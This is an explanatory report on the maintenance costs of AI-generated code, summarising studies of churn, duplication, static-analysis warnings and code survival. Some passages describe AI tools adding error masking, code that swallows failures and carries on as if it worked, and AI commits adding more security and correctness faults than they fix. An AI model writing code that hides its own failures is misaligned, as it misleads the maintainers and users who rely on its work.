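# The Maintenance Costs of AI-Generated Software

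## What does it cost to maintain software, and what could AI change?

Software maintenance is all the work done on a program after its first release, including fixing faults, adapting it to new laws and devices, adding features, and restructuring code to make later changes easier. Programs do not wear out, but they have to change as the world around them changes, and a successful program usually takes more labour after its release than before it. AI tools built on large language models (systems trained on vast amounts of text and code to generate both) now write a large share of new software. Most of the excitement about these tools concerns how quickly they produce a first version. How much of the time saved remains after years of maintenance depends on later costs, which often fall on other people.

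### One feature, from first commit to rewrite

An online shop might want to let customers enter a discount code at checkout. The shop's program is stored in a repository, which holds all its files and the full history of changes to them. A developer writes the feature and saves her work as a series of commits, each recording a set of edits with their author, the date and a short explanation. When the feature works on her own machine, she opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add her commits to the main version of the program. Automated tests run, and a colleague reviews the change, ideally line by line, asks for two corrections and approves it. She then merges it. Once the next release makes the feature available to customers, all further work the team does on it is maintenance.

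A week later a customer discovers that using two codes together pushes the price below zero. The quickest fix is a revert, a change that undoes the earlier merge. The developer then repairs the feature, replacing 40 of the 200 lines she had added. Churn is the share of new lines that developers change or delete soon after writing them, often within two weeks, so here it is 20%. High churn may mean that the code was not ready, but a team that responds quickly to customer feedback also produces churn.

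Over the next year, colleagues need the same discount calculation for invoices, refunds and the mobile app, and each pastes in a copy. The four copies are a code smell, a pattern that works but makes code harder to read, test or change. When the tax rules change, for example, someone has to find all four. Static analysis tools, which inspect code for likely problems without running it, can flag such copies. Eventually a developer refactors the code, restructuring it without changing what it does, by replacing the copies with one shared function.

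### Debt, principal and interest

The pasted copies saved time at first but created extra work later. Programmers call such shortcuts technical debt, after an analogy by the programmer Ward Cunningham. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, an account of building cash-investment software, Cunningham (1992) wrote that "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." He argued that a little debt speeds development if the team promptly repays it with a rewrite. Until then, every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest. The principal is the work of fixing the code, and the interest is the extra time each later task takes until that work is done.

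Suppose the copies saved the shop's developers one day, merging them into a single function would take two days, and every change to the discount rules takes half a day longer while the copies remain. After four changes, the team has spent two extra days, which are the interest, and still needs two days to merge the copies, which are the principal. If the rules had never changed, the shortcut would have caused no extra work, whereas a bank loan accrues interest regardless. The same applies to AI-generated code, so mediocre code at the centre of a busy program can take more work to maintain than bad code that nobody touches.

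The software writer Martin Fowler thinks the analogy also misleads people about timing. In *Technical Debt*, he argues that taking shortcuts to deliver sooner works only for weeks, not months, because poor design soon slows a team by more than the shortcuts saved. The term has broadened since 1992, when Cunningham used it for immature first versions. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, extends it to many kinds of shortcuts and adds that not all the reasons for taking them are bad.

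### The 70% figure

The evidence suggests that maintenance makes up more than half of a program's total cost, but it doesn't support a much more precise figure. Papers on software often open with an estimate of about 70%, which *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) takes from an analysis by Barry Boehm, who studied the economics of software. The software engineer Robert Glass gives a range of 40 to 80%, with an average of 60%, in *Frequently Forgotten Fundamental Facts about Software Engineering*, and Koskinen's collection of older estimates includes one of 67% from 1979. These numbers are old. George Mason University's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* warns that the textbook percentages for the different types of maintenance come from studies of the early 1980s and probably no longer hold, though they are all that anyone has.

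Glass estimates that enhancement, meaning new capability in an old program, takes roughly 60% of maintenance cost and error correction only about 17%. People also misread the maintenance figure as the cost of fixing bugs. Since he puts maintenance at an average of 60% of a program's lifetime cost, fixing errors comes to about a tenth of the lifetime cost, and adding features after release comes to more than a third. A tool that helps developers add features to existing programs therefore helps with maintenance, and some of AI's measured productivity gain is a maintenance gain.

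Glass's most useful estimate here may be that maintainers spend about 30% of their time understanding the existing product. He holds that maintenance otherwise consists of nearly the same tasks as building software. If time and cost are roughly proportional, understanding old code costs nearly twice as much as correcting its errors. AI could therefore raise or lower maintenance costs considerably by making code harder or easier to understand, even if the number of bugs stayed the same.

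### From autocomplete to agents that work alone

Early assistants, such as the first versions of GitHub Copilot, worked as autocomplete. They suggested the next line or block while the developer typed, and she accepted or rejected it, so she had seen, at least briefly, every line that went into the code.

Coding agents spread in the first half of 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a goal. The model receives a task and replies with an action, such as opening a file or running the tests. A surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to a record of the task. The model uses the updated record to produce the next action, and the loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete.

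Many developers work beside such an agent, approving its steps and correcting it. Others hand over a bug report and get back a finished pull request, so the first person to read the code may be the reviewer. Rahman and colleagues class Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex as supervised agents and only Devin as fully autonomous. In practice, the amount of supervision depends as much on how people use an agent as on the product. Robbes and colleagues describe how developers can approve every action or set an agent to accept them all automatically.

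In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code, began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to company figures reported by EconoTimes in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents drafted 110 million pull requests that month. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, describes this count as a minimum because it includes only agents that GitHub can detect. It also covers pull requests rather than lines, so the share of new code that comes from these tools may differ.

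Developers' own estimates support this. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 15,000 professionals between May and July. On average, they estimated that agents alone wrote about 47% of their work code in the previous month, while they wrote 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% without any. The shares add up to 112% because respondents picked ranges and the analysts used midpoints. Scaled to a total of 100%, the agents' share is about 42%.

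The share varies widely between companies and projects. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the result, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million repositories of critical open-source software, the freely shared code that much other software depends on. Agents co-authored 10% of pull requests in those repositories in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October. Nobody has measured the share across the whole industry. A fair estimate for late 2026 is that agents draft at least two fifths of the changes on GitHub, a similar share of professional code, and a smaller share of critical open-source code, where maintenance matters most.

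### How AI could raise the later cost, or lower it

AI could raise maintenance costs most simply by producing more code, since somebody has to test, secure and update all of it. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with agent help are larger than those by people alone. Code reuse may also decline. An agent works from a limited amount of text at a time, and unless it searches for the shop's existing discount function, it can write another copy in seconds. A person writing the function by hand would have more reason to look for an existing one.

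Developers' understanding of the code is harder to see and perhaps matters more. Everyone on Cunningham's small team had at least a general knowledge of all the code, and he warned that too much unconsolidated code leads to narrow specialists and then to an inflexible product. A developer who has only skimmed an agent's code starts out like someone who has inherited a stranger's program.

Adopting AI agents can also add to the work of code review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. The worry about cursory review therefore applies to teams that don't spend this extra time. Teams may be tempted to skimp because agents' pull requests are also more spread out. Rojas reports that about 87% of them touch several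 files, against 79% of other pull requests.

But agents will also write the tests that a hurried developer skips, which makes later changes safer. They can explain unfamiliar code to a newcomer. To work well, they need written guidance on a project's structure and conventions, which records knowledge that people previously kept in their heads. Refactoring may matter most. Cunningham credited object-oriented programming, which builds programs from self-contained modules, with making technical debt tolerable to repay. If an agent can merge the shop's four discount functions in an hour instead of two days, repaying that debt takes little work, and a sensible team can take on more. Somebody still has to ask for the refactoring and check that it didn't change how the program behaves.

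Experiments have not settled whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements and risks. Results varied with the prompt, the task specification and the developer's expertise.

### Telling AI code from human code

To compare the upkeep of AI code with that of human code, researchers must first tell them apart, and finished code carries no reliable label. Many agents sign their commits, either by using their own account or by adding a line that names the tool as co-author. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories for these signatures. They found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, in the October 2025 snapshot. Searching only for the agent's own account,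 the signal most adoption studies rely on, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Codex is the largest agent by pull requests but is almost absent from signed commits, and counting pull requests misses 79% of the projects with signed Claude Code commits. Developers can also switch the signatures off.

Configuration files, which hold an agent's settings and instructions, show that a project has prepared for an agent but not which lines the agent wrote. Of the 21,078 projects with Claude's files in April 2026, 63.6% also had commits with its signature. Checking for both files and signed commits finds more projects that use agents. In a sample of 128,018 GitHub projects, Robbes and colleagues found agent files in 12% and signed commits in a further 11.5%. They estimated total adoption by February 2026 at between 22% and 29%.

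A classifier can identify AI-written code from the code itself, without a signature. In *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) trained one on Python functions. The human examples were mainly functions from 2018, before capable models existed. To produce the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English and a second wrote a new function from the description. Given one function of each kind, the classifier rates the AI one as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time. The researchers used it to estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States at the end of 2024. The classifier is somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations, it covers only Python, and it must label a function human or AI even when a person rewrote half of it.

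Usage logs, kept by a tool's maker or an employer, record who used the tool and which suggestions they accepted. In a study cited by Robbes and colleagues, Meta used such logs to trace 8% of its code to its in-house assistant, CodeCompose. Logs are precise about the tool they cover, but they miss anything developers paste in from other tools and may not show what developers rewrote after accepting a suggestion. Outsiders can seldom inspect them.

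Unlabelled AI code gets counted as human code, which usually makes the two groups look more alike than they are. When Daniotti and colleagues corrected for misclassification in their data, the estimated effects of AI grew. Careful authors therefore use the term "AI-attributed code", because the records used to identify it are incomplete.

### Trends, comparisons and trials

Trends over time are the easiest evidence to gather. The analytics company GitClear has reported rising code churn and duplication in the years after Copilot's release. Such trends cover enormous amounts of real code, but Robbes and colleagues object that without traces of who used AI, researchers cannot separate its effect from everything else that changed in those years.

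A difference-in-differences design adds a comparison group. If firms that adopt an AI tool go from 10 faults a month to 14, while similar firms without it go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is the adopters' rise of four minus the other firms' rise of two, or two faults a month. The method assumes that faults would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the tool. A firm that buys AI because it is about to rush out a new product violates that assumption. Chen and Stratton use a staggered version, which makes use of differences in when firms adopted. Related studies follow merged lines of code for months and report a hazard ratio, which is the chance that an AI-attributed line changes at any given moment divided by the same chance for a human-written line.

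Randomized trials avoid self-selection because researchers assign access to the tool at random. Their results on speed conflict. In a trial of 95 programmers, those with Copilot built a small web server 55% faster, while in another trial, developers using Cursor in early 2025 were 19% slower. Daniotti and colleagues point out that trials typically run for short periods and count everyone with access as a user, however little they use the tool. The short duration is the bigger problem for studying maintenance, because a trial that ends when the code first passes its tests measures no maintenance unless the researchers then time other people changing the code.

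## Are codebases gaining duplicated and faulty code since AI assistants arrived?

Codebases have gained duplicated code since about 2022, and developers now move and reuse existing code much less. AI tools probably explain part of this, though nobody has measured how much. The evidence on faults is more mixed, because AI-attributed commits both add and remove a great many detectable problems in open-source projects. Almost all the numbers come from the histories of real repositories.

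### What GitClear counts

The most quoted numbers come from GitClear, whose chief executive, William Harding, leads the research. In *Coding on Copilot*, Harding and Kloster (2024) classified 153 million lines that developers changed between January 2020 and December 2023, in both commercial customers' repositories and popular open-source projects.

A moved line is one that a developer cuts from one place and pastes, unchanged, into another file or function. Developers do this when they gather scattered code into a shared module, so GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of refactoring and reuse. A copy/pasted line appears identically in several files or functions within a single commit, not counting programming language keywords. GitClear measures churn over two weeks, and a churned line may also be an added or updated line.

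If the online shop's developers cut their discount calculation and paste it into a shared module, those lines count as moved. If one of them pastes the calculation into the invoice and refund code in one commit, the lines count as copy/pasted. If a colleague pastes a copy into the mobile app a month later, it isn't counted, because the original is not part of that commit. Harding and Kloster therefore thought the true amount of copying might be double what they measured.

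### From the 2024 edition to the 2026 edition

The table shows the shares of all changed lines from the 2024 edition, followed by a later comparison of 2022 with 2025 from GitClear's slide deck *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI*.

| Year and dataset | Moved | Copy/pasted | Churned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, 2024 edition | 25.0% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| 2021, 2024 edition | 24.8% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| 2022, 2024 edition | 20.5% | 9.4% | 4.0% |
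| 2023, 2024 edition | 16.9% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| 2022, later slides | 20.6% | 9.6% | 3.3% |
| 2025, later slides | 6.9% | 16.9% | 5.1% |

The 2024 edition became famous for its forecast that churn would reach 7.1% in 2024, double the level of 2021. Harding and Kloster made the forecast by having a GPT-4 model fit a curve to four years of data. It was too high, as churn in the later dataset was 5.1% in 2025. The two datasets also have different churn figures for 2022, so part of any small change comes from which repositories GitClear includes. The forecast underestimated the changes in copying and moving. It put moved lines at 13.4% and copy/pasted lines at 11.6% in 2024, and both have since gone well past those figures.

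The 2025 edition of GitClear's report, *AI Copilot Code Quality*, covered 211 million lines up to the end of 2024, the first year in which copy/pasted lines outnumbered moved ones. Bowley's *Gitclear's latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact* highlighted a 44% fall in the share of moved lines that year. The most widely repeated figure was for duplicated blocks, meaning five or more lines that repeat adjacent code. LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025) reported an eightfold increase in their frequency during 2024, while GitClear's own page for the report advertised "4x more code cloning".

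GitClear's current edition covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that GitClear found duplication up 81% and moved code down 70%. GitClear also found a 74% fall since 2023 in "legacy refactoring", its term for changes that update or remove code last touched more than 12 months earlier. New commits contained 35% fewer calls to other functions.

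Error masking, where code catches an unexpected error or a missing value and carries on without dealing with the cause, rose by 47%. For instance, if the shop's discount function fails to load the tax rate, a masked error might let it continue with a rate of zero, so the customer would get a wrong price and nobody would get an error report. Harding told LeadDev that maintainers eventually have to work out which of these safeguards someone added for a reason and which the model added as a shortcut.

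GitClear's duplication figures are inconsistent across editions. An eightfold rise in 2024 alone and an 81% rise between 2023 and 2026 could describe the same quantity only if duplication had collapsed in between, but Harding says it kept rising, so the definition or the sample has probably changed. The 81% figure is the better one to use, and the eightfold figure, which people still repeat, is outdated. Harding also sees signs of levelling off in the newest data, with duplication growing more slowly than before and churn rising only somewhat.

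### Heavy users write more of everything

Until recently, GitClear could only compare trends in code with trends in AI adoption. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) used records from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code to link individual developers' AI use with their work over 2,172 developer-weeks between September and December 2025. Harding grouped the developers, who all worked on commercial teams, by AI use, from non-users to "power users", roughly the top 5%.

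GitClear's Diff Delta score measures output by estimating how much lasting, substantive change a developer makes. Non-users of AI assistants scored 221 a week and regular users 938. Regular users also churned 87 lines a week, against 9 for non-users. Averaged over several measures, regular users produced 4.2 times as much as non-users, so they churned about twice as many lines for the same output.

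Most of that gap comes from who the heavy users are. Harding lists three reasons: senior engineers often adopt AI early, start-ups write code and adopt new tools faster, and developers use AI more in weeks when they are already working intensely. When he compared regular users with their own work in the same week a year earlier, the gain shrank to about 25%. That comparison controls for fixed differences between people, but not for changes such as a promotion, a new project or another year's experience.

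Two other results complicate the usual reading of GitClear's work. Regular users of AI tools copied and pasted 4.1 times as many lines as non-users, which is almost exactly in proportion to their output. If the tools were the main source of duplication, the people who use them most should have produced more of it per unit of work. Harding suspects that senior developers remove the copies before they reach production, and he expects junior developers to do worse as they adopt the tools. Regular users also wrote four times as much test code. Harding leaves open whether this code takes longer to change afterwards, which is the most important question for maintenance.

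### How much of the trend comes from AI?

GitClear's multi-year data show that the character of code changed as AI tools spread. The 2024 edition reported a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use, but this rests on three yearly points, and the Copilot figures were assumptions (none in 2021, 5 to 10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023). Two unrelated quantities that both rise for three years can easily correlate that closely.

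Under the same assumptions, something other than AI must account for much of the fall in the share of moved lines from 2021 to 2022. The share fell 4.3 points, from 24.8% to 20.5%. Even if a tenth of developers used Copilot in 2022, changed as many lines as everyone else, and stopped moving code, the share would have fallen by only about 2.5 points. The rest of the fall may have come from a change in GitClear's customers, or from companies putting more money into new products than into tidying old ones.

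In the 2026 edition, AI-assisted commits make up a quarter of all commits. If they contained no moved code and everyone else behaved as before, they would need to be about seven times as large as other commits to produce a fall of 70%. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with agents are larger, but seven times is a lot. AI use that left no trace probably explains part of the gap. People may also be moving less code in the commits they write themselves, perhaps because a team that can regenerate a function in seconds has less reason to share one.

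Shares can also mislead. If developers moved the same number of lines in 2025 as in 2022 but changed three times as many lines in total, the moved share would fall from 20.6% to 6.9% without any drop in refactoring. A tripling is unlikely, since GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* gives a 9% rise in the median developer's output over those years, though that measure of output is not a count of lines. The fall in legacy refactoring calls for the same caution, because a company that launches three new products will spend a smaller share of its work on old code even if it maintains that code exactly as before.

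GitClear also has a commercial interest, because it sells tools that detect the problems it reports. In its January 2026 report, it invites managers to generate the same data for their own teams. This is a reason to seek independent confirmation but not to dismiss the work, because GitClear publishes its definitions and its January findings did not fit a simple story of decline.

Researchers who compared AI work with other work have found smaller problems than GitClear's trends would suggest. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found that agents' pull requests contained more Type-4 clones than human ones. These are pieces of code that do the same job but are written differently. A count of identical lines misses them, so GitClear's measure could understate this kind of duplication. Reviewers were also less negative about the agents' pull requests, which suggests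 that they didn't notice the redundancy or didn't mind it. But He and colleagues found no statistically significant change in duplication in 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor. And in the open-source projects studied in *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), the share of commits that fix bugs rose by only 3.63% after adoption, which could easily be chance, and testing habits did not change broadly.

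Taken together, this evidence makes it likely that AI tools add duplication, but GitClear's percentages are a poor guide to how much.

### Before and after 302,579 AI commits

Trends in whole codebases cannot show which commit introduced a problem. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of its kind, traced problems to individual commits.

They searched public records of GitHub activity from January 2024 to March 2026 for the signatures that AI tools leave, and found 587,118 candidate repositories. They kept the 12,770 with at least 100 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. They then scanned each repository's full history for AI signatures and kept those with production code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. After they narrowed the tools to GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin and dropped commits they could not analyse, they had 302,579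 commits from 6,299 repositories.

The researchers ran static analysis on every file a commit changed, using the versions just before and just after the commit. They matched warnings between the two versions by rule, message and approximate position, so that an old problem that had only moved to a different line wasn't counted as new. A warning counted as introduced if it appeared only after the commit, on a line the commit had changed, and as fixed if it appeared only before.

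The commits introduced 484,366 problems, which fall into code smells, correctness issues and security issues. Code smells made up 89.3% of the total. The most common smell was broad exception handling, where the program catches every possible error, often without acting on it. This is much the same as what GitClear calls error masking. Correctness issues are faults that can make the program fail, such as a reference to an undefined variable. Security issues include exploitable holes and risky patterns that later changes could turn into holes.

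| Type of problem | Introduced | Commits affected | Compared with problems that AI commits fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 25,740 | 439,817 fixed, slightly more than introduced |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 1,650 | More introduced than fixed |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 5,142 | About 1.5 introduced for each one fixed |

Only 27,677 commits, or 9.1%, introduced any problems, but those commits averaged more than 17 each. Correctness issues were concentrated in even fewer commits, about one in 180. Most of them are undefined variables, and a single missing import can trigger a warning everywhere the program uses the imported name. One of these faults came from a commit by Devin to Firecrawl, a popular open-source project. The new code passed a value called "cache" that didn't exist, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. The maintainer took 42 days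 to fix it.

AI commits removed 7,069 more code smells than they added, a margin of under 2% that could result from how the method counts them. The method ignores new smells on lines a commit didn't touch, such as a variable declaration left unused when the commit deletes the only line that used the variable. But it counts deleting code that contains a smell as a fix. Even so, adding and removing about the same number is a fairly good result, because these commits presumably added much more code than they deleted, which implies fewer smells per line.

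The AI commits did, however, leave the projects worse off in correctness and security. Liu and colleagues think the tools handle simple, repetitive cleaning well but have more trouble with problems that require understanding how the whole program behaves. This explanation fits the data, but they did not test it. They advise reviewing correctness and security with particular care, which seems right even if the explanation is wrong.

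The researchers then looked for each introduced problem in the latest version of its repository. Of the 464,900 they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. Older problems were about as likely to remain as newer ones, even though developers had had more time to remove them. The rate was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old, with no steady trend between. Developers seem to remove most problems within weeks and leave the rest alone, but comparing groups of different ages can't establish this, because the older commits came from earlier tools and partly from different projects. The number of surviving problems passed 100,000 by February 2026, mainly because the number of AI commits grew so quickly.

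Problems can also disappear without being repaired, because every problem in a file counts as gone when someone deletes or rewrites the whole file. Two of the researchers checked 99 flagged problems by hand. They judged 86% to be real and found that the automatic check of whether a problem was still in the code was right in 85% of cases.

Articles often quote two outdated figures from the first version of this study: that "over 15%" of every assistant's commits introduce a problem, and that 24.2% of those problems survive. In the revised version, the share of commits that introduce a problem ranges from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. These figures can't be used to rank the tools, because people use them for different tasks in different projects.

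Liu and colleagues include no human baseline, and their research questions don't require one. They left it out because unlabelled AI code would end up in any "human" group. That choice is defensible, but it means the study can't show whether people writing the same changes would have introduced problems in 5% of commits or in 15%. Problems can also persist in human code. Earlier work by Tufano and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that code smells enter during ordinary development and can stay for a long time. Headlines that present the 22.7% as a special failing of AI code therefore go further than the evidence.

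### Small projects and large ones

*GenAI's Hidden Cost* (Niemeyer and Wessel, 2026) followed 1,091 open-source Python projects over time. It used an interrupted time series, a method that estimates a measure's trend before an event, here the spread of generative AI, and then tests whether the trend's level or slope changes afterwards.

Code debt began to grow significantly faster in small and medium projects but held steady in large ones. In the large projects, architectural debt, which concerns how the parts of a program fit together, fell faster than before, while design debt rose significantly.

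Large projects usually have more reviewers and stricter automatic checks, which could explain why their everyday code didn't get worse. An interrupted time series without a comparison group can't confirm this, and it can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes at about the same time. The difference between small and large projects is still informative, because an industry-wide change would have to affect them differently to produce it.

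*State of Software 2026* (2026), by Software Improvement Group, a firm that sells assessments of software quality, found that in companies' private code, AI-generated code scored lower on maintainability than human-written code, and that the gap widened as codebases grew. It also found that AI had generated only 1.9% of the code that enterprises run. This share can be so small even though agents draft two fifths of the changes on GitHub, because large companies have decades of older code. It also means that these companies have barely begun to maintain AI-generated code.

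### What the literature reviews add

A review that pooled these mixed results would be valuable, but the existing reviews can't do it. In *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?*, Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gathered 104 sources and concluded that language models often amplify familiar kinds of debt in code, design and documentation. They also describe "fast-integration debt", in which teams merge generated code faster than they can check it and weaken their oversight as a result. Only 31 of the sources are formal publications. The other 73 are blogs, forum posts, industry reports and similar material, which is good evidence of what practitioners worry about but weaker evidence of how often those problems occur. Many blogs and reports of this kind also repeat GitClear's figures, so a long list of sources may contain few independent measurements.

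Ehsani and colleagues found no standard benchmark for debt in AI-generated code. They also summarise earlier comparisons of debt-detection tools, which showed that the tools often disagree about what counts as debt. The 24 studies Garousi and colleagues reviewed use tasks, datasets and measures that differ too much for the results to be combined into one estimate.

### Debt that developers admit to

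Static analysis can't detect whether anyone has tested or understood a function. Developers sometimes note these gaps in comments marked with words such as TODO or FIXME, which researchers call self-admitted technical debt. In *TODO*, Al Mujahid and Imran (2026) searched public Python and JavaScript projects for comments from November 2022 to July 2025 that mentioned both an AI tool and one of these markers.

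Al Mujahid and Imran started with 6,540 distinct comments about AI-generated or AI-suggested code. Of these, 96 (1.5%) also contained a debt marker, close to the 1.9% that an earlier study found among code comments in general. By this measure, developers don't flag AI code as debt more often than other code. After they read the 96 comments and discarded false matches, 81 remained.

The kind of debt is more distinctive. In the earlier study, 72% of admitted debt concerned poor design and only 2% concerned missing tests. Among the 81 AI comments, 41% concerned design, 21% tests, and 21% unfinished features. Developers seem to accept a plausible first version from the tool and put off checking it. In 34 comments they were unsure whether the code was right, and in 22 they blamed the AI for a specific fault or for redundant code. But in 19 comments they described AI as helping to reduce debt,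 for example by drafting tests.

Eighty-one comments are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and they come only from developers who chose to name the tool and admit the problem. Someone who pasted in code without reading it would leave no such comment. The collection may be most useful for showing a kind of debt that the older categories hardly cover. One developer kept a function that Copilot had suggested and wrote beside it, "I have no clue what the regex is doing". A regex is a compact pattern for matching text. This one may work perfectly, and static analysis might well find nothing wrong with it, but the next person who has to change it will need to work out what it does.

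## Is code written by AI rewritten sooner than code written by people?

Developers do not generally rewrite AI-attributed code sooner than human code, at least in the open-source projects that researchers have followed. Code from supervised agents, among which GitHub Copilot contributed the most, lasts about as long as human code or longer by almost every measure. For Devin, the autonomous agent, the result depends on how lifespan is measured. It is less clear whether AI-attributed code needs more bug fixes. One large study found that it does, but a reanalysis of other data could neither confirm this nor rule it out.

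The worry began when GitClear reported rising two-week churn, which suggested that teams merge AI code quickly and soon throw it away. To test this, researchers have to follow individual lines after they are merged and compare those written by agents with those written by people.

### How to read a survival curve

A survival curve shows, for each day after the merge, the share of new lines that nobody has changed or deleted. In the online shop, the developer replaced 40 of her 200 new lines after a week, so the curve for that feature stays at 100% for a week and then drops to 80%. Two-week churn is roughly how far the curve has fallen by day 14.

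When a study ends, many lines are still unchanged, and some have been in the program for much longer than others. The usual way to handle this is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which counts each line for as long as researchers observed it. Suppose researchers follow 100 lines, and developers change 10 of them on day 5, which leaves 90% unchanged. On day 20 the study ends for 30 recently merged lines, so 60 remain under observation. On day 30 developers change 6 of those 60, so the estimate falls by a tenth, from 90% to 81%. Treating the 30 lines that left the study as permanently unchanged would give 84%, and leaving them out would give 77%.

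The hazard ratio condenses two such curves into one number. If developers change 1 in 1,000 of the remaining human lines on a given day, a ratio of 0.83 means they change 0.83 in 1,000 of the remaining AI lines that day. These daily chances compound, so if the ratio stays constant, the share of AI lines still unchanged equals the human share raised to the power of the ratio.

In *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), for example, developers had changed 34.5% of the human lines by the end of the study, with each pull request given equal weight, leaving 65.5% unchanged. Raising 0.655 to the power of 0.83 gives about 0.70, so a ratio of 0.83 predicts that they had changed about 30% of the AI lines. The observed figure was 28.0%. The gap is partly because the researchers calculated the ratio within repositories and adjusted it for pull request size, while the percentages pool all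 the repositories without that adjustment. Much of the AI code was also newer, so developers had had less time to change it.

Researchers normally report the ratio with a 95% interval, which is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference.

### Same projects, one vote per pull request

For *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests from five coding agents. They kept 215 established repositories that had merged work from agents, people or both, where they found 1,470 merged agent pull requests and 1,332 human ones. They left out third-party and auto-generated code and tracked each of the remaining 648,959 lines until the end of 2025, which allowed at least five months of follow-up for every line. Their main model compared AI lines only with human lines in the same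 repository, because some projects rewrite everything faster than others.

Developers changed the AI lines later than human-written lines, with a ratio of 0.83 (interval 0.75 to 0.93). The supervised agents accounted for the difference, with a ratio of 0.76, while Devin's ratio of 0.95 was indistinguishable from 1.

This result holds only when each pull request counts once, however many lines it adds. Rahman and colleagues illustrate why with a hypothetical repository that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. In that repository, 91% of the human-written lines have changed, but they all come from 1% of the human pull requests. In the real data, counting every line equally moved the overall ratio to 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20. Counting each pull request once is better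 for describing a typical contribution, while counting lines is better for describing what has happened to the code as a whole.

The advantage of AI code also took time to appear. The ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days and 0.65 after 90 days, so the single figure of 0.83 averages quite different periods. In the first 14 days, developers changed 8.3% of the lines from supervised agents, 9.6% of human lines and 12.0% of Devin's.

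Timing may explain part of the late advantage. The median merge date was 18 June 2025 for supervised agents' pull requests and 9 April for human ones, so the two groups went through their later months at different points in each project's life. When the researchers compared supervised-agent code only with human code from the same repository and month, the ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.24. Few repositories had both kinds of code in the same month, so this estimate is imprecise. The evidence that AI code lasts longer is weaker than the evidence that it does not disappear sooner.

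### Two studies that point the other way

Code written by people lasted longer than code written by AI agents in a study of about 110,000 pull requests from June to August 2025. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, sampled 1,560 commits from each of five agents and the same number from people. They checked whether all the lines each commit added were still there after three days, one week and three weeks. Nearly half of the human commits were intact after three days, and a smaller share of each agent's commits was intact at every check.

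The differences were small. In random pairs of one human and one agent commit, the human commit did better 5 to 14 percentage points more often than the agent commit did (Cliff's delta).

Small commits also do better on this measure, because a commit fails if even one of its lines changes. The median pull request in the data was 60 lines for humans and 376 for Claude Code. If every line had an independent 1% chance of changing, a 60-line commit would stay intact about 55% of the time and a 376-line commit about 2% of the time. Real lines change in groups, so the true effect of size is much smaller. Size can't explain the whole result, since Codex also did worse than humans and its changes were about as small as theirs. Popescu and colleagues measured from the first commit of a pull request rather than from the merge, so some of the rewriting may be corrections that reviewers asked for.

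In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked every line added to 182 active open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026, and recorded which later commit changed or deleted it. At the end, 75.8% of the AI lines were unchanged, against 65.6% of the human lines. However, the hazard ratio was 1.11, meaning that AI lines were changed or deleted at a slightly higher rate. The two results differ because the AI lines were newer on average, so they had less time to be changed, and because the model compared lines within the same repository and adjusted for the kind of file. The interval around the ratio, 0.85 to 1.45, includes 1, so the study doesn't show an overall difference.

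The reasons for the changes did differ. Xia and Miller sorted the later commits by purpose, using file types and keywords, with a language model for unclear cases. Developers and agents corrected faults in AI lines at 1.49 times the rate for human lines (interval 1.05 to 2.12). Most of these corrections were ordinary bug fixes, which had changed 4.0% of AI lines and 2.7% of human lines within 180 days. Corrections are a small part of all changes, so this difference hardly affects the overall ratio.

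The ratio also varied widely between projects. Xia and Miller calculated it separately for each of 177 projects and found that it tended to be higher where teams merged more pull requests without review, by about 6% for every 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. Skipping review could plausibly raise the ratio, but all six project characteristics in the model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

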